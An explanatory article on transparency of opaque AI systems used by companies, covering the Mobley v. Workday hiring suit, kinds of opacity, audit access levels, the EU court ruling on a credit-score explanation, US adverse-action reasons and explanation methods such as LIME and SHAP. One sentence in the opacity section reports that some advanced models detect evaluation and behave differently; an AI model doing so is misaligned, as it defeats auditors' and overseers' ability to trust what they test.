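# Transparency and accountability for opaque AI systems used by companies, and the limits of inspecting them

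## What makes an AI system opaque and what it means to see inside it

An AI system is opaque, or a "black box", when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot see or understand how it gets from one to the other. Companies use opaque systems to score borrowers, screen job applicants, suspend workers and answer customers. Some of the opacity is deliberate, because companies guard their software as property, but some comes from how the systems work, and even their builders cannot fully explain individual results.

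Disputes over these systems often start with a decision about one person and lead to audits, in which someone outside the team running a system checks it against stated criteria. The disputes then extend to the models, the data behind them and the duties of organisations that build or use AI.

In hiring, the information needed to explain a decision can be spread across several companies. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in federal court in northern California, job applicants allege that screening features sold by Workday, a maker of personnel software, discriminated by race, sex, age and disability. One feature compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches an opening, and a third brings up past applicants for recruiters. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes filings of 10 November 2026 in which Workday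 calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that two different companies built the features using different data, and that each employer switches them on and configures them.

Take one applicant whom such a feature ranks low and whom the recruiter never calls. Anyone who wanted to reconstruct the reasons might have to go to four places:

- The model provider, which built the scoring model, holds the model itself and the records of its training.
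- The software vendor, which put the model into a product, holds the product's code and, if it kept them, logs of which feature ran on which application.
- The employer holds the settings it chose, the job posting and whatever the recruiter did with the score.
- The data supplier, if the provider bought its data, knows where the examples came from and whom they leave out.

The applicant has a résumé and a rejection email, or just silence.

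One company can fill several of these roles, so the law usually distinguishes only two. A provider builds an AI system or model and supplies it to others (US state laws say "developer"). A deployer uses an AI system in its own work, as the employer does here. Deployers often cannot inspect much of what they have bought. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, an EU training text on data protection, gives the example of a hospital that builds a chatbot on another company's language model. The supplier is unlikely to share the model's full configuration, but the hospital is still responsible for the patient data it controls.

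Workday has made the scattering part of its defence in *Mobley*. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, and Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. It adds that applicants report the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If so, applicants cannot tell from a rejection whether AI was involved. The court has yet to rule on these arguments. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that Workday had already failed in June 2026 to escape claims that its software unlawfully weeded out applicants at other companies.

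### Secrecy, lack of training and scale

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity that people often conflate. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, summarises them. The first is intentional concealment, where a developer keeps components such as the training data or the training algorithm inside the organisation. The second is technical illiteracy, where the person looking at the system lacks the knowledge to understand what they can see. The third is a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning, which weighs a very large number of factors at once, and the way people reason.

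When an AI system is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, disclosure can solve the problem. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses the example of COMPAS, a proprietary statistical tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Wisconsin's Supreme Court could not verify the tool's method, but it let sentencing judges keep consulting it, with written warnings. In Rost's view, trade-secret law was the only real obstacle, since any reviewer with statistical training could have assessed the tool's reasoning once they had access to it. Disclosure does not have to be public. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* points out that a university would help cheats by publishing how its cheating detector works. EU law deals with this problem by letting regulators demand the information while binding their staff to confidentiality.

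An AI system can also be opaque because people lack the training to understand it. A rejected applicant without that training gains little from receiving the source code unless someone else can use it on their behalf. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016), a paper on data-driven decisions in public life, proposes better education in computing and independent experts who advise the people affected.

Disclosure helps least when a system is opaque because of its scale. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), some people could in principle understand a given model, but it has too many connections for them to feasibly work through all of it. *The Tyranny of Data?* suggests choosing models that people can interpret, though these may be less accurate. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) favours having the system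 supply explanations along with its decisions. This could help with technical illiteracy and scale, but it does little about a company that wants to keep its methods secret.

Rost thinks the problem is even worse with the most advanced models. Some of them detect when someone is evaluating them and behave differently, and full access to the model and its training logs does not solve that. Rost hypothesizes that opacity changes in kind as systems grow more capable, based on six cases rated by one person. For a résumé screener, the three older kinds of opacity are probably enough to consider for now. A log can show whether a feature ran on a particular application, provided somebody kept the log and a court can obtain it. But there may be nobody at any of the companies who can explain why the model gave that application a low score.

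### Inside a trained model

A very small model makes the problem of scale easier to grasp. The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, uses the perceptron, a design from 1958. It takes a few yes-or-no inputs, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds up the results. If the sum passes a threshold the output is one, and otherwise it is zero. With inputs x, weights w and threshold t, the output is one when

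w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > t

Suppose a perceptron screens job applicants on three facts: a degree (weight 0.5), five years' experience (0.4) and a gap in employment (−0.3). The threshold is 0.7. An applicant with the degree, the experience and a gap scores 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.6 and fails. The same applicant without the gap scores 0.9 and passes. Anyone who can see the weights and the threshold can explain exactly why the first application failed.

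A training program sets such weights using a collection of examples, called the training data. It adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs come close to the answers in the examples. If the examples are past applications and the employer's decisions on them, a habit in past hiring, including an unfair one, can end up in the weights.

Modern neural networks stack units like this in many layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Activations are the numbers that the units compute for a particular input. The model computes new activations for each applicant, but its weights stay the same until someone retrains it. A large language model has billions of weights.

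Creel notes that someone with the input and the weights could trace the response of every unit in a smaller network and work out the final result. It would still be unclear why the network got the answer right or how much each unit contributed. The three-line calculation above is an explanation because each weight belongs to something a person can name, which is not true of most weights in a deep network.

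Creel asks what a skilled person with full access to a system might still fail to know about it, leaving aside opacity caused by secrecy or technical illiteracy. In answer, Creel divides transparency into three kinds.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, meaning the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output. Climate models tend to lose it as they grow. Scientists build them by joining separate models of oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, and programmers then add "kludges", local fixes that make the combined model run but have no basis in theory. After enough kludges, the high-level description of the algorithm may no longer be accurate.

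Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, implemented the same model in two standard software packages and compared the results. The comparison exposed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about, even though they knew which calculation they wanted the software to perform.

Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a program ran on one occasion, on a particular machine with particular data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and reading the code will not reveal this. Reading the code can also miss problems in the data. Risk scores that use prior arrests take on any racial skew in whom the police arrest, and finding that skew requires knowing how the data were collected and how the software uses them.

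Having one of these kinds of transparency does not guarantee having another. For a hiring tool, functional transparency would mean knowing the rule by which it ranks people, and structural transparency would mean knowing how its weights and code produce that ranking. Run transparency would mean knowing which version of the software was used in a particular case, with which settings and on which text. A rejected applicant may mostly need run transparency, but Creel warns against mistaking knowledge of one traced path for knowledge of the whole program. Even a very tangled program can have a path that is easy to follow, such as one that leads straight to an error message. A sound account of one rejection therefore does not show how the software treats other applicants.

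The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that where opacity cannot be removed, scientists should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Creel replies that there is often no independent way to check a computed result, so even partial transparency helps to catch mistakes. This reply seems especially strong for hiring, because employers almost never find out how rejected applicants would have done in the job, so they can learn little by trial and error.

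### Three kinds of access

How much an outsider can learn about an AI system depends on how much access the company gives them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set out the terms that many discussions of auditing now use in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

Black-box access means being able only to send a system inputs and read its outputs. White-box access means being able to examine a model's weights and activations. Casper and colleagues also include the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access covers the levels between the two, as when a company shares some activations but withholds the weights. Outside-the-box access covers a model's training data, code, documentation, logs and internal test results. How much of this access an audit needs is disputed.

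More access to the model does not make up for missing information from outside it. An examiner with every weight of a risk-scoring model would still not know how the police had recorded the arrests. The logs that could show whether Workday's software ever scored a given applicant are also outside the model. An employer that buys finished software may itself have little more than black-box access and knowledge of its own settings.

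### Seeing, understanding and holding to account

Even if everyone involved in the applicant's rejection handed over all they had, it might not be enough, media and technology scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without knowing*. They write that people who call for transparency sometimes equate being able to see a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Their article presents ten limitations of the transparency ideal. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) identify three of the assumptions behind that ideal: that seeing is knowing, that a system will stay the same while it is inspected, and that the people inspecting it are not subject to its power. All three look doubtful in hiring. Providers retrain models, employers change settings, and an applicant who has obtained the code still has no job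 and no leverage.

Some evidence suggests that people can see inside a system without understanding it. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite experiments in which clear, simple models did not help people make better decisions. They also cite David Heald, a scholar of public sector accounting, who called transparency "nominal" when nobody can understand and use the information provided. An organisation can cause this deliberately by releasing so much material that no one finds the part that matters. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) adds that disclosure can give users a false sense of control or shift the work of checking a product on to them.

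Forced disclosure would still have achieved a great deal in the case of COMPAS, because experts were ready to read what was disclosed. *Rideshare Transparency* (2024), a paper on the apps that manage drivers, makes a modest version of Ananny and Crawford's claim that is hard to dispute: revealing a system's parts and data is not enough on its own to understand or govern it. Somebody also has to be able to examine what is revealed and object to it. *Transparent to whom?* calls this a "critical audience" and concludes that without one, nobody can hold algorithms accountable.

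Transparency, explanation and accountability are often used interchangeably, but they mean different things. Transparency is access to information about a system. An explanation is an account of why a result came about, in terms that a particular person can follow. Accountability is a relationship between an organisation and someone with power over it. The political scientist Mark Bovens set three conditions for accountability, which Rost restates: others can observe the organisation's conduct, a competent body can require the organisation to justify it, and that body can impose consequences.

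Rost finds all three in the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers submit evidence before they sell a device, advisory committees question it, and the agency can order a recall. With COMPAS, trade secrecy blocked access to the information and no regular forum required the developer to justify errors, although several jurisdictions have restricted or withdrawn such tools.

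The applicants in *Mobley* have a forum in the court, which can impose consequences if they win, but they seem to lack information. On 9 March 2027, Judge Rita Lin is due to hear their motion to sue as a class and Workday's motion to break up the group that has joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the filings, Workday says that the data the applicants obtained do not include anyone's age, that their expert therefore did not analyse age, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

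## An Austrian credit refusal and the right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people demand an explanation of some automated decisions, whereas the applicants in *Mobley* had to sue to find out what software did with their applications. It was unclear how much the explanation had to include until the case of an Austrian woman, known in the court papers as CK, who was refused a mobile phone contract for €10 a month.

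The operator turned CK down because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's finances, had automatically assessed her credit as too poor. The Court of Justice of the European Union recounts in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

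The company had given CK only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the GDPR, because CK could not work out from this how the company had predicted her behaviour. The court held that the company should at least have explained properly why it could not say more.

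The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet gave CK nothing further. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, refused to act because it thought the company had already done enough. CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which had to decide exactly what the company owed her. It appointed an expert, who listed the minimum:

- the personal data about CK that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
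- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company gave her on each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value, as when everyone in one age band gets the same number of points

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answers against other people's scores from the six months before and after her own. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, his opinion to the Court of Justice before its ruling, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) adds that the expert asked for at least 25 comparable cases in which the people could be identified.

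The information that Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK showed very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on a profile that showed her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court reasoned that her right would be worthless if she could not verify what the company told her, since any company could send incorrect information. In February 2022 it asked the Court of Justice whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can verify it, and what should happen when verification would expose trade secrets or other people's data.

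### When a score is already a decision

The phone operator refused CK, but Dun & Bradstreet had to provide the explanation. The Court of Justice addressed this division of roles in an earlier case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, and put CK's case on hold until it had decided that one.

A lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving a poor assessment of her from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked about it, the agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, which is much the same as Workday's defence in *Mobley*.

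The argument mattered because the GDPR guarantees this kind of explanation only for decisions that have serious effects and that software makes without real human involvement. If a score only helped to prepare a decision, the agency would owe no explanation. The lender might owe one, but it would not know how the agency had calculated the score. The Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023. According to Richard de la Tour's summary, the court ruled that producing a score about someone's ability to pay is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on that score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person.

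National courts decide how strongly a lender relies on a credit score, but the companies have the facts. An applicant can rarely tell whether a lender refuses everyone below a certain score or treats the score as one consideration among several. CK had an advantage because the operator had told her it was refusing her over her credit rating.

### What the Court required

The Court of Justice gave judgment in CK's case on 27 February 2025. It started with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents differ between the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese words are closer to "useful" and the Romanian one to "relevant", while the English and German words can also suggest that something is easy to understand. The Court decided that these meanings complement one another, so a company cannot pick the least demanding. It also read "the logic involved" broadly, to mean all relevant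 information about the procedure and principles by which a company uses personal data to reach a result.

The Court then considered the purpose of the right. Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons for it. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. Legal scholars had argued for years over whether the GDPR contained such a right, partly because only its preamble, which is not binding, explicitly mentions an explanation.

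A company must therefore describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", briefly and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must also be able to understand how the company used that data. A general leaflet about credit scoring would not be enough, and a company cannot refuse to explain because its system is complex.

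Sending the algorithm does not satisfy the duty either. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The expert in Vienna had said almost the opposite, that CK could understand her profile only with the formula and an account of how each value in it was set. They seem to disagree because the Court was thinking of the customer, while the expert was thinking of somebody able to check the company's work.

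The Court suggested instead that a company could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. Dun & Bradstreet might, for example, tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years longer. It could do so without revealing its formula, and CK would have a specific claim to dispute if the company had her address history wrong. The Court said only that the Vienna judges "could" find such a statement sufficient, so companies may explain their decisions in other ways. It did not discuss how a company should find the right counterfactual or prove that it is accurate, which is difficult.

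The Court dealt separately with CK's two contradictory credit ratings. If Dun & Bradstreet had never given her the profile it prepared for the operator, she could demand a copy under the ordinary right of access to personal data. That right also lets her check whether the data are correct. If the two results did differ, the company had to explain why the profile was worse than the score it had reported to her. This may be the most useful part of the judgment for CK, because a general description of the scoring method would not resolve the contradiction.

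However, the Court did not adopt the expert's list or say that CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. A company could still describe a procedure it never used. The Court's handling of trade secrets is probably the best protection against that.

A company that wants to withhold information because it is a trade secret or concerns other people must now give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a law because the interests must be weighed case by case.

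In practice, this could mean that Dun & Bradstreet gives the Vienna court its formula and the 25 comparison profiles, and an expert tests whether the formula produces those scores and CK's. CK might learn only whether the company's account was true. The Vienna court had already pointed out that someone who lacks the details may be unable to contest the decision properly. This arrangement still looks like a fair compromise, because CK would need an expert to interpret the formula anyway. But it depends on a public body being willing to do the work, and Vienna's council had declined to enforce even a final judgment.

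The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court, so the court in Vienna had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must send CK.

### Two newer rights in Europe

The GDPR right has a large gap. If an employee seriously considers an application and does not rely heavily on the score, the decision is no longer fully automated, and the applicant may have no right to an explanation of the software's part in it. Two newer EU laws cover some of these decisions.

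Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from certain "high-risk" systems, including most of those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, but the EU has since delayed many of the duties attached to high-risk systems.

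The other provision is Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which is narrower in scope but gives people more rights. A consumer can use it whenever a lender's creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee made the final decision. The lender must explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. Because this is a directive, consumers rely on the national laws that implement it, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026.

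| Right | Who can use it | Against whom | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), since May 2018 | Anyone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects | The organisation responsible for the processing, which can be a credit agency | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data |
| AI Act, Article 86, from August 2026 in the original timetable | Anyone significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems | The deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
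| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8), from November 2026 | Consumers whose credit check involves automated processing | The lender | An explanation, a hearing and a review |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, reasons required since the 1970s | Applicants refused credit or given worse terms on an existing account | The lender | The specific principal reasons |

Neither of the newer rights would clearly have helped CK. The directive does not treat a continuing service as credit merely because the customer pays in instalments, so it probably does not cover an ordinary phone contract. Under Article 86 she would have had to ask the phone operator, which may have known only the score. It is also uncertain whether a formula that gives a few facts equal weight counts as an AI system. For someone in her position, the GDPR is still the strongest option, mainly because the SCHUFA ruling lets people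 go directly to the company that calculated the score.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, to require American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, close an account or worsen the terms of an existing one. The lender must either send the reasons or tell applicants how to get them, so applicants do not have to suspect that software was involved to get an explanation.

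Regulation B, which puts the Act into effect, requires the lender to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must be factors that the lender really used. Under the official commentary, a lender that used "age of automobile" must disclose it even if the applicant cannot see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan. A lender may not tick the nearest reason on a sample form if the true one is missing.

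The commentary also describes ways to identify the reasons when a lender uses a points system. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 30 points for income, 5 for length of residence and 12 for existing debts, while those who just passed averaged 32, 15 and 16. The shortfalls are 2, 10 and 4, so the lender reports length of residence as the main reason, followed by existing debts. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on all the others, so there may be no fixed points to compare.

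The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, rejected model complexity as a defence for failing to give reasons in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular to the bodies that enforce the law. A lender may not use an algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. Some lenders rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has made its decision. The CFPB warned in a footnote that these only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to confirm that the approximation is accurate, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

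*CFPB Releases a Warning But No Helpful Guidance on Machine Learning* (2022), written by industry lawyers for Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, called the circular's statements "hardly novel" because Regulation B had never made an exception for machine learning. It also complained that lenders still had no approved method of deriving reasons from such models. That complaint was fair, because the CFPB had told lenders to validate their explanations without saying what would count as validation.

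On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew the circular along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said that it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody relied on the old guidance heavily enough to require keeping it. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". According to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, the CFPB also withdrew a 2023 circular on the proper use of the sample forms that day.

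The withdrawal had limited legal effect because the circular was an interpretation. The Act and the wording of Regulation B that the circular quoted still require specific reasons, and applicants can still sue. But a federal agency is now less likely to pursue a lender whose reasons are vague or wrong, and applicants are badly placed to notice a wrong reason themselves.

A 2026 change to Regulation B affects what an applicant can do with an accurate reason for a refusal. The regulation had recognised the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking lending rule that fell much harder on a protected group, such as women or members of an ethnic minority. The lender could defend the rule by showing a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The wording dated from 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity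 Act Protections*, a critical account by a consumer advocacy organisation. The CFPB removed that wording in a rule issued on 22 April 2026. Its page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, confirms that under the new rule the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no liability for unequal effects.

The change took effect on 21 July 2026. The law firm Cooley notes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that intentional discrimination remains illegal, including deliberately using a neutral-looking factor as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. State laws and the Fair Housing Act may still make lenders liable for unequal effects. Another firm, Greenberg Traurig, writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act.

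The duty to give reasons is not among the main changes that Cooley describes, but the changes affect how an applicant can use those reasons. An applicant might learn, for example, that length of residence was the main reason for a refusal. If that factor mostly excludes recent immigrants, the applicant could once have used the regulation to argue that it had an unjustified effect on people of certain national origins. Under the new wording, the applicant would have to show that the lender designed or applied the factor with the intention of disadvantaging those people, and a list of reasons would not show that intention.

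American applicants also learn less about each factor than the Court of Justice seems to expect for CK. The CFPB noted in its circular that a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". In the United States, "length of residence" is an adequate reason even if the applicant can't tell whether one more year would be enough or ten, which a counterfactual would show. But American lenders send the notice to everyone they refuse, while CK had to complain, win in court and then go back to court.

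### The case against relying on explanations

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), a well-known paper published before the GDPR took effect, the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that a right to an explanation is "probably not the remedy you are looking for". They objected partly on legal grounds, because the right covered few decisions, its wording was uncertain and companies could plead trade secrecy. The Court of Justice has since answered much of this, though the right still applies only to fully automated decisions.

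Their other objections have held up better. They doubted that the explanations computer scientists could produce would match what the law seemed to promise, especially for models with many inputs. They also warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right looks powerful on paper but the people who hold it lack the time, money and expertise to use it. Privacy law already had this problem with consent, since people agree to terms they never read. Many of the harms also fall on groups, and individuals cannot detect those harms from their own files. Edwards and Veale put more hope in certification, outside scrutiny, and duties that apply even if nobody complains, such as assessing a system's risks before using it.

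CK's case gives them a good deal of support. More than five years passed between her victory in the Federal Administrative Court and the judgment in Luxembourg, over a contract worth €10 a month. The Vienna court needed an expert to work out what an adequate answer would contain. Few people would pursue a claim that far, and a company that knows this can answer most requests badly at little risk.

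Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles gave the most persuasive legal reply in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that information is meaningful when it helps a person exercise their other rights. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly when it tied the explanation to the right to contest a decision. On this view, an explanation is worth having as long as it reveals something the recipient can challenge, even if they never understand the whole system.

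CK's case supports this reply too. The same company whose assessment led to her refusal also gave her a good score, and someone checking average results across thousands of customers would probably have missed this. Her complaint also helped others, since it led the Court to reject an Austrian law that had restricted everyone's access. Lenders may also behave better because they expect to be asked for explanations. American courts have said that one purpose of the duty to state reasons is to make lenders less inclined to discriminate.

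Another problem with relying on regulators instead is that their priorities change. In less than three years, the CFPB went from threatening lenders over opaque models to withdrawing its guidance, while the statutory right to reasons stayed in force. Edwards and Veale did not propose abolishing individual rights, and their argument is strongest against treating an explanation as sufficient. Even if Dun & Bradstreet eventually gives CK a complete and truthful account of her score, she will not learn from it whether the formula gives lower scores to women or to everyone in her part of Vienna.

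## What explanation methods can tell a refused loan applicant

The Court of Justice left open how Dun & Bradstreet should work out what would have changed CK's result. Computer scientists have several methods for explaining a single decision. Most produce post-hoc explanations, and the most popular need only black-box access to the model. A lender's formula small enough to check by hand illustrates what these methods can do.

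Suppose a lender scores applicants as follows, with income and debt in thousands of euros:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.1 × debt − 0.8 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores above zero. One applicant earns €30,000, owes €12,000 and has one missed payment on her record. She scores 1.5 − 1.2 − 0.8 = −0.5, so the lender refuses her. The average applicant earns €35,000, owes €8,000 and has 0.25 missed payments, for a score of 0.75.

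### Three ways to explain the refusal

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates a complicated model for people similar to one applicant. It generates many hypothetical applicants who differ slightly from her, gets the model's score for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The lender's model is already a weighted sum, so LIME recovers its weights, which are 0.05, −0.1 and −0.8. From the last two, the applicant can see that €1,000 less debt would raise her score by 0.1 and one fewer missed payment would raise it by 0.8. With a more complicated model, the weights would be approximate and would hold only for people much like her.

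Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, the best-known method based on them, divides a score among the applicant's characteristics. The calculation starts from a reference, here the average applicant, and switches one factor at a time to the refused woman's value. Changing income first takes the score from 0.75 to 0.5, changing debt takes it to 0.1, and adding the missed payment takes it to −0.5. In many models the size of each step depends on the order of the changes, so the method averages over all possible orders. In this formula the order makes no difference:

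| Factor | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 35 | 0.05 × (30 − 35) = −0.25 |
| Debt | 12 | 8 | −0.1 × (12 − 8) = −0.4 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.25 | −0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = −0.6 |

The shares add up to −1.25, which is the gap between her score and the average. A lender that had to give one main reason would name the missed payment.

A counterfactual explanation for the same applicant is that without the missed payment she would have scored 0.3 and received the loan. She would also have received it with an income above €40,000 or debts below €7,000. All three statements are true, and software usually looks for the one with the smallest change, but somebody has to decide whether one fewer missed payment is a smaller change than €5,000 less debt.

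Shapley shares involve a similar choice, because they depend on whom the lender compares her with. The lender could choose someone who only just qualifies, with a score of 0.1, the same income, debts of €14,000 and no missed payments. Compared with that person, her shares are 0 for income, +0.2 for debt and −0.8 for the missed payment. Her debt now counts in her favour, though it counted against her in the first comparison and the model and her data are the same.

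Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to pick the reasons that US lenders must give for a refusal, and the bank later applied for a patent on the procedure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that the procedure allows several references, but its worked example uses a strong applicant, at the 75th percentile on every factor. They prefer a reference close to the pass mark, like the one in the commentary to Regulation B, because the notice should show people where they fell short of approval.

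### If the missed payment is a clerical error

Suppose the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name, and the applicant should have scored 0.3 and received the loan. None of the three methods would reveal the error, because they examine only how the model responds to data, not whether the data is correct. The LIME weights, Shapley shares and counterfactuals would still accurately describe what the model did with the false record.

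The applicant may spot the error if the lender mentions the missed payment. But the lender could instead tell her that she would have qualified with an income above €40,000, which would give her no reason to suspect a mistake in her record.

The philosophers Huang and Grote (2026) describe a similar case in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt relative to her income. A counterfactual about that ratio would alert her to the error, since she can calculate the correct figure. But clerical errors tend to be random, so no procedure for choosing counterfactuals can ensure that she gets that one. Huang and Grote recommend the much simpler step of showing applicants the data the bank holds on them and asking whether it is correct.

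Shapley values can even draw an applicant's attention away from an error in her record. Shanklin and colleagues describe a model in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice with room for only two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either unlisted factor would remove all 4 points. If the lender has recorded her credit use wrongly, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

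### What counts as a wrong decision

Contestability is an affected person's ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it overturned. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that the usual explanations provide very little of it. They judge whether a decision is wrong by the lender's own aims, so an applicant does not first have to win an argument about how banks should lend.

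A lender wants to lend to people who will repay. Let y be 1 if a person would repay and 0 if not. The normatively correct decision is simply y: approve those who would repay and refuse the rest. Nobody knows y in advance, so the lender has to accept some risk. It sets a threshold τ and approves people whose chance of repaying is above it. If x stands for the true facts about a person, the epistemically correct decision is to approve when

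P(y = 1 | x) > τ

The lender does not know this probability either. It uses a model's estimate based on the facts on file, and those facts may be wrong. A refusal is epistemically wrong if the applicant's true chance of repaying is above the threshold, whether the error lies in the model or in the file. It is normatively wrong if the applicant would have repaid. If an applicant's true chance was below the threshold but they would have won the lottery and repaid, the refusal was epistemically correct but normatively wrong.

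An explanation seems to expose a wrong decision when it conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found an example in the German Credit dataset, a standard collection of 1,000 loan applicants. Their model refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344, but the counterfactual explanation showed that it would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME, another explanation method, also indicated that asking for more money improved this person's chances.

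If two almost identical applicants should get the same answer, then either the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382 is a mistake, but the explanation does not show which. In a simplified version of the paper's counterexample, a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 0.5, but its faulty model doubles the true chance when that chance is low. The lender refuses an applicant whose true chance is 0.2, because the model estimates 0.4, and approves one whose true chance is 0.26, because the model estimates 0.52. The refused applicant can correctly point to the other's approval as evidence of an error, but the error is the approval, since the lender should have refused both.

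Freiesleben and colleagues describe this as showing that an error exists "somewhere" nearby. They prove a weaker result for LIME, which can show that the model's probability is wrong for a similar person even if no decision changes. Most models make some errors near most people, so a nearby error is a poor argument for overturning a particular decision. The common-sense rule may also be mistaken. A lender can rightly treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and a very high income can come with irregular self-employment.

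The German example probably makes explanations look more revealing than they would be at a real lender. It came from a decision tree that the researchers deliberately let grow without limit, and it classified only 68% of test cases correctly. Approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate, since 70% of the applicants in the data are good risks. A lender's properly tested model should contain fewer such absurdities for an applicant to find, although the logical point holds for any model.

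### Evidence that could overturn it

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that would give a lender reason to reverse a decision by its own standards.

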